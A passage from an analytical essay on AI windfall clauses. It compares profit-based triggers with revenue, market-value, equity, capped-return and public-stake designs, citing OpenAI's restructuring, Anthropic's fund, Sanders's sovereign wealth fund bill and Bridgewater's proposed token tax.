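| American, public | 0.20 | 1.92 | $228 billion |
| British, near £10,000 | 0.55 | 1.78 | $195 billion |
| American, private | 0.91 | 1.65 | $164 billion |
| Costa Rican | 3 | 1.06 | $24 billion |

The two lowest estimates would cost the distributor less than a tenth of its money, and the estimate for private American companies would cost it about a third. None of them can be applied with confidence to a trillion-dollar firm, because most of the companies studied are far smaller. A giant would have more ways to lower its profit and far better advisers. But a company can often lower its taxable income without lowering the profit it reports to investors, and the clause uses the published accounts. The 2020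 schedule also has no notch, so the Costa Rican figure mainly shows the risk of careless drafting and weak checks on costs.

Devereux and colleagues found no sign that small companies moved profit between years when the government gave four months' notice that the zero rate would end. This is only mildly reassuring, because no company could have saved more than about £1,900 by doing so.

Also, economists can detect bunching only because thousands of companies have profits near the same threshold. A distributor might have just one signatory there, with a profit of 0.98% of GWP, and no way to know what that company would have earned without the threshold.

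### Growing for decades without profit

The threshold matters much less to a firm whose profits never approach it. Suppose a signatory has sales of $500 billion, a 2% profit margin and growth of 15% a year, while GWP grows by 5%. It keeps its prices low and spends the rest of its revenue on research, staff and equipment.

| Years from now | Sales | Sales compared with GWP | Profit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
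| 0 | $0.5 trillion | 0.4% | $10 billion | 0 |
| 20 | $8.2 trillion | 2.6% | $164 billion | 0 |
| 30 | $33 trillion | 6.5% | $662 billion | $1.5 billion |

After 30 years this firm could be the largest employer and the main supplier of AI in much of the world, and it would owe less than 0.005% of its sales. Few companies have ever grown this fast for so long, but a 2% margin is higher than Amazon's was in 2014.

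A firm that avoids the trigger could still make its owners extremely rich, which is the outcome the clause is meant to address. Shares rise when investors expect future profits, and a founder can sell some or borrow against them. In early 2015, soon after Amazon reported a loss, *Forbes* estimated Jeff Bezos's fortune at about $35 billion. A windfall clause would have collected nothing from Amazon while he built that fortune.

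Investors limit how far a firm can hold down its profits through low prices and reinvestment. They value a growing company because they expect it to pay them eventually, and to do that it would normally have to report profits. Amazon itself began to earn large profits after about two decades. The AI suppliers above the 0.1% threshold are reporting profits even during a building boom, so a strong market position tends to lead to reported profits.

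Delay can even help the distributor. If a firm in the 20% bracket reported another $100 billion of profit today, the distributor would receive $20 billion. If the firm instead invested the money at 15% a year for 20 years and then reported the whole $1.6 trillion as profit, the distributor would receive about $327 billion, which is worth $49 billion today at a 10% discount rate. The distributor would be better off waiting, provided the investment succeeded and the firm still paid.

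People who lost their jobs in the meantime would have received nothing, though. The second condition also becomes less certain as the firm grows. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse to pay dividends as long as the business brings in enough cash. By the time such a firm reported a windfall, it might have spent 20 years hiring lawyers and lobbyists and making governments dependent on its systems.

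## Revenue, market value and equity as alternative triggers

A firm that grows for decades without reporting a profit still has revenue, and its shares can still make its owners rich. A clause could therefore use revenue or market value as its trigger, or give the distributor shares long before any windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss market value, shares and caps on investors' returns as variations on their design. They call market value especially promising but don't give a schedule for any of the three.

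### One firm under each design

Suppose a signatory has $1 trillion of revenue, no profit and a market value of $10 trillion. OpenAI was in a similar position, on a much smaller scale, in 2025. Investors valued it at about $500 billion that October, and it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion for the year, according to Quartz (2026).

For a fair comparison, the revenue and market-value versions below keep the brackets and rates of the 2020 schedule but replace reported profit with an assumed figure. The revenue version assumes that profit is 20% of revenue, a margin O'Keefe and colleagues call unusually high. The market-value version assumes that profit before tax is one-twentieth of market value, which is consistent with investors paying about 25 times after-tax profit at a 21% tax rate. The other terms are also assumptions, except in the last two rows, which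 use the rates in real proposals. GWP is at its 2025 level.

| Design | Terms | What the firm gives |
|---|---|---|
| Profit share | 2020 schedule | Nothing |
| Revenue | 2020 schedule, assumed profit of $200 billion | $0.8 billion a year |
| Market value | 2020 schedule, assumed profit of $500 billion | $3.8 billion a year |
| Shares in advance | 5% of the company | Shares now worth $500 billion |
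| Convertible bond | Becomes 5% of the company once profit reaches 1% of GWP | Nothing yet |
| Cap on returns | Investors can collect 100 times the $50 billion they put in | Nothing until they have collected $5 trillion |
| Tax on AI use | 35% of revenue | $350 billion a year |
| One-time public stake | 50% of the company | Shares worth $5 trillion |

The revenue and market-value versions collect little because they keep the 2020 report's high thresholds. Under the market-value version, the windfall threshold is a company value of about $23.7 trillion, more than twice the value of this firm. Changing the trigger stops the firm from avoiding payment by spending all its income, but the designers would also have to lower the thresholds to collect a large sum from it.

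### Revenue

Revenue is what customers pay, so a revenue trigger takes effect once sales are large enough. A firm can lower its profit by shortening the assumed life of its servers, setting money aside for lawsuits or hiring unnecessary researchers, but none of these lowers its revenue.

Revenue still depends on some accounting choices. If a developer sells $100 billion of AI services through a cloud company that keeps 20%, the developer may record revenue of $100 billion or $80 billion, depending on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. The same money can also count as revenue for several companies when a developer pays a cloud company and the cloud company pays a chip maker. A single company that did all three jobs would record only the final sale.

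Revenue's main drawback as a trigger is that it doesn't measure how much the owners keep. The table compares three signatories that each have $10 trillion in revenue.

| Profit margin | Profit | Owed under the profit schedule | Owed under the revenue version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 trillion | $0.8 billion | $174 billion |
| 20% | $2 trillion | $174 billion | $174 billion |
| 60% | $6 trillion | $974 billion | $174 billion |

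The revenue version would take 87% of profit from the firm with the lowest margin and 3% from the firm with the highest. This is a poor fit for a clause aimed at concentrated wealth, since high margins often reflect weak competition. It also fails the designers' test that a signatory should always gain by earning more. In the 20% bracket, it takes 4 cents of each extra dollar of sales, so a firm that makes 3 cents on the dollar would lose money by growing.

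Britain faced this problem in 2020 when it introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. A company with a low profit margin can choose to have its tax calculated from that margin, and one with no margin owes nothing. This protects struggling companies, but it also makes the tax depend on profit again, which companies can find ways to hide.

Customers may end up paying much of a revenue charge, because it raises the cost of every sale. Amazon responded to Britain's digital services tax by raising the fees it charged sellers there by 2%.

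The hedge fund Bridgewater has proposed a much larger charge, a 35% "token tax" on AI use. According to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* (2026), the firm estimates that the tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. If that is a yearly figure, taxed spending on AI would be about $1.7 trillion a year. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens.

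Bridgewater's tax would begin immediately rather than after a windfall. It would cover loss-making developers, which a profit share misses, but the hypothetical firm above would have to raise prices, borrow or spend less to pay $350 billion a year. Bridgewater sees an advantage in taxing AI work because it thinks AI shouldn't be taxed more lightly than human labor. Companies could avoid part of the tax by running open models on their own computers, unless the government also found a way to measure and tax that use.

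### Market value

The price of a company's shares reflects the profit investors expect it to make. A market-value trigger can therefore apply years before the company makes that profit, and reinvestment doesn't delay it if investors think the money is well spent. O'Keefe and colleagues like this trigger because a firm would struggle to lower its market value without upsetting its shareholders.

That protection has a gap, because a company can shrink its market value by giving its shareholders cash. Suppose a signatory worth $30 trillion borrows $2 trillion to buy back shares. The remaining shares are worth about $28 trillion, and the shareholders have received $2 trillion in cash, so they have no reason to object. In the 20% bracket, each $1 trillion of market value costs a signatory $10 billion a year, so the buyback would save it $20 billion a year. The clause could close the gap by adding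 the company's debts to its market value and subtracting its cash.

Share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with the business. A fall in interest rates can raise a company's value even if its sales haven't grown. A signatory could owe money based on a $10 trillion valuation in December and be worth half that when payment fell due in April. Using the average share price over the year would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't help a firm in a bubble that lasted for years.

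Private companies have no daily share price, and their reported values come from occasional sales of new shares. Those values are often too high, because the newest investors usually get better terms than everyone else. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev studied 135 American start-ups with reported values above $1 billion and found that the reported figures were 48% above fair value on average. A signatory could also keep its reported value down by delaying fundraising or having related investors buy at a low price. For private companies, the contract would need an independent valuer, whose assumptions the parties would dispute.

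O'Keefe and colleagues point out the other main problem, that a firm could owe money in a year with no profit. A flat 1% charge on OpenAI's value in October 2025 would have cost it about $5 billion, or 38% of that year's revenue. A firm that had to sell shares to raise the cash would probably get a lower price when investors were nervous.

The firm could instead give the new shares directly to the distributor. In 2021, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman proposed a tax under which large companies in the G20 countries would pay 0.2% of their market value each year and could pay in shares. At that rate, the hypothetical firm would owe $20 billion a year. Existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning slightly less of the firm, which would keep its cash for wages and data centers.

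### Shares and convertible bonds granted in advance

A signatory could also give the distributor a fixed share of the company when it signs. The distributor then benefits from any growth in the company's value, even if the company reports no profit. A 5% stake set aside when Amazon was founded, if not diluted by later share issues, would have been worth about $7 billion at the end of 2014, while a windfall clause would have collected nothing by then.

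Ownership also counters several kinds of avoidance that a profit share struggles to prevent. In a spin-off, the distributor receives shares in the new company like every other shareholder. If the founder sells a valuable model to another business for less than it is worth, the remaining shareholders lose money too, and some of them may sue. Determining how much the distributor owns requires no rules about depreciation or consolidated accounts.

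The firm could still reduce the value of the distributor's stake by issuing cheap shares to insiders, or by giving the distributor a class of shares that receives smaller dividends, so the contract should forbid both. The stake would be less effective against founders who leave to start another company, since the distributor would have no claim on the new one.

Shares provide no cash until the company pays dividends or the distributor sells them. Selling a large stake could push the price down, while keeping it leaves the distributor's whole budget dependent on one firm. Owning shares would also give the distributor a financial interest in the company facing weaker rivals or lighter regulation.

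O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving a non-profit organisation convertible bonds that turn into shares only when the firm achieves windfall profits. Banks issue similar bonds, but theirs convert when the bank is in trouble.

Converting all the bonds at a single profit threshold would create a notch, which the 2020 schedule avoids. At a profit of 1% of GWP, the signatory might be worth about $23.7 trillion. Converting the bonds into 5% of the company would then cost its other shareholders about $1.2 trillion, so they would want profit to stay just below the threshold. Converting a few of the bonds at each of many thresholds would reduce the problem.

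The bonds could also hinder their own conversion. Quartz reports that OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion loss in 2025 from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, which are rights to obtain shares later. If a signatory had to record a similar loss whenever its bonds rose in value, its success would reduce the profit that triggers conversion. The clause could avoid this by excluding revaluations from profit.

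### Caps on returns and the OpenAI warrant

A cap limits how much each investor can receive. In the version O'Keefe and colleagues describe, a share pays its holder dividends until they reach a set total, and the distributor gets everything after that. Its advantage over a charge on the company's profit is that it treats an early investor who has made a hundred times their money differently from a pension fund that bought in later and has barely made a gain.

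The cap works only when the company pays its owners, so a firm that reinvests everything can postpone it indefinitely. After an investor reaches the cap, every further dollar goes to the distributor, so the investor has no financial reason to want higher profits. Bostrom's original ceiling had the same weakness. Investors at the cap who still controlled the company might prefer to spend its money on perks or on projects they liked. O'Keefe and colleagues add that having shareholders who can receive no more dividends would be legally complicated.

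OpenAI adopted caps in 2019 and abandoned them when it reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock. Its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that could bring it more shares. The foundation also kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors.

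Suppose the caps had limited all other owners to a total of $1 trillion, an illustrative figure. The table compares what the Foundation would receive over the company's life under that cap with what it would receive from an undiluted 26% stake, excluding the warrant.

| Total paid to all owners | Foundation's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
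| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The Foundation gave up most of the money it would have received if profits became enormous, the case windfall clauses are written for, and gained in more ordinary outcomes. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presents this as an advantage because the Foundation now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that it previously held the bulk of the rights to future profit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the company. The right price depends on how likely enormous profits were, and nobody can determine that from the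 company's current accounts.

The warrant was meant to return some of that upside to the Foundation. It lets the Foundation obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number increases with the final price. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of shares covered.

Suppose the Foundation holds a warrant to buy 100 million shares at $10 each, issued when the share price is $1. If the price is $10 or lower after 15 years, the warrant is worthless. At $11 it is worth $100 million, and at $20 it is worth $1 billion, or 50 million shares at the new price. There is no notch because the value rises gradually from zero.

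The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. If it issued no more shares, a tenfold rise in its share price would bring its value to $5 trillion in 2040, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If world output grew by 5% a year, $5 trillion would be about 2% of GWP. A company worth that much might have a pre-tax profit of roughly 0.1% of GWP, which happens to be the level at which token payments start under the 2020 schedule.

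Unlike a windfall clause's threshold, the warrant's price threshold doesn't rise with the economy. If GWP grew by 20% a year, it would be more than 15 times larger after 15 years, and OpenAI could pass the milestone while shrinking relative to the world economy. The price also has to be high at the end of the period, so the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant if the price soared but fell back by 2040. A yearly clause would have collected money along the way.

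The 26% stake has already made the Foundation very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. It also held rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, which probably means the warrant. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of the combined value. Because it had held the new shares for only two months, this is weak evidence of its future giving, but it shows that a large stake does not necessarily bring a large budget.

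### Public stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would go much further than any company has offered. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would leave the US Treasury with half the equity in each large AI company. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so it would also reach the suppliers that earn most of the profit today.

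Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that a company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days. The bill also has rules to stop companies from avoiding the tax by becoming foreign. New companies would owe the tax when their AI sales reached $200 million, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*.

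The tax starts automatically at an economic threshold, but $200 million is far too low to indicate a windfall. The threshold also creates a notch, where a small rise in sales triggers a huge tax bill. The owners of a start-up with $199 million in sales and a value of $4 billion would lose about $2 billion if it signed one more large customer. Many founders would stop growing the company, or split it if the law let them.

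*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% yearly dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. That dividend would total $350 billion. The other shareholders would be entitled to the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and NVIDIA together earn about $620 billion before tax from all their businesses. Unless profits rose a great deal, the fund would have to sell shares to pay the dividend, which would shrink its stake.

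The shares would carry votes, unlike those in the 2020 report's version. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use those votes to promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals. This addresses the question of control that O'Keefe and colleagues left aside. Reason (2026) objects that the commissioners would have to put those goals ahead of the company's finances, which could destroy the wealth the fund was meant to share. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so he would presumably accept some loss of profit.

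Others have suggested smaller stakes. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had raised the idea that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. The table compares these ideas with Anthropic's promise of shares to its own fund.

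| Plan | Taken at the start | Taken later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of shares | More shares if the price is over ten times higher after 15 years |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of shares, if stockholders approve | Another 2% for each 50% rise in value, if the board agrees |
| Altman's reported idea | 5% of shares | No later increase reported |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of shares in companies above $200 million of AI sales | 50% of any other company that passes the threshold |
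| Bridgewater's tax | 35% of spending on AI use | The same rate continues |

None of these plans uses profit or GWP as a trigger. All of them take something at the start, and only OpenAI's warrant requires growth comparable in scale to a windfall.

### Taking a share now or waiting

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their clause with a "Sovereign Automation Fund", a public body that would buy shares in AI companies and give people votes and dividends. They see advantages in starting at once, because the company gets used to sharing before the sums are large and new investors know what they are buying. A firm that has never paid anything might resist much harder when a huge payment is about to come due.

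An immediate stake also does not require forecasting how large a windfall will be, when it will come or whether it will appear as profit. Jensen and Bar Dea, who help run Bridgewater, warn that waiting until AI is deeply embedded in the economy could make its disruptive effects much harder to address.

Shareholders also bear the cost of an equity gift sooner, since giving away 5% of a $500 billion company costs them $25 billion today. In the 2020 report's example, a windfall clause has an expected cost of about $1.1 billion, but that rises to around $100 billion for a firm with a 10% chance of a windfall within ten years. Directors of such a firm could find a gift of shares easier to defend than a windfall clause, because everyone can see what the shares are worth.

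A fund that bought its shares would face other obstacles. O'Keefe and colleagues note that companies commonly use "poison pills", which make a takeover ruinously expensive, against buyers who acquire as little as 10% to 15% of their shares. Large stakes in competing firms could attract antitrust scrutiny, and Alphabet's share structure makes it impossible to buy control on the market. The shares would also cost a great deal, since even $600 billion, the most Bridgewater expects its tax to raise, would buy only 6% of companies worth $10 trillion.

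If the US government took shares without paying, it would avoid the expense but invite a constitutional challenge, because it must pay just compensation when it takes private property. Calling the measure a tax might help, since courts rarely treat taxes as takings. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) consider a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and opponents would argue that a tax on owning a company is a direct tax. No court has ruled on a tax that takes half of a company's shares.

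There is also a political objection to the government owning part of what it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, says the government cannot remain neutral towards companies that it partly owns and also taxes, investigates and buys from. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund as insurance against regulation and competition. He contrasts such a fund with Norway's, which spreads oil money across thousands of companies worldwide.

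Concentrating the money in AI does have one advantage over Norway's approach. The shares would tend to gain value if AI took people's jobs, so they would be worth most when people needed them. A private distributor could offer this protection without making the regulator a shareholder, and could help people outside the United States, whom all the American proposals largely leave out.

A clause could also combine a small stake now with a larger one later. For example, a signatory could immediately grant 2% of its shares, without voting rights, and a warrant worth a tenth of any market value above 5% of GWP. The $10 trillion firm would give shares worth $200 billion under the first part and about $408 billion under the second, and would need no cash for either. If its value never passed 5% of GWP, it would give only the 2%. The firm would still have a reason to split in two to stay under the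 threshold, so both halves would have to take over the warrant and count their values together.
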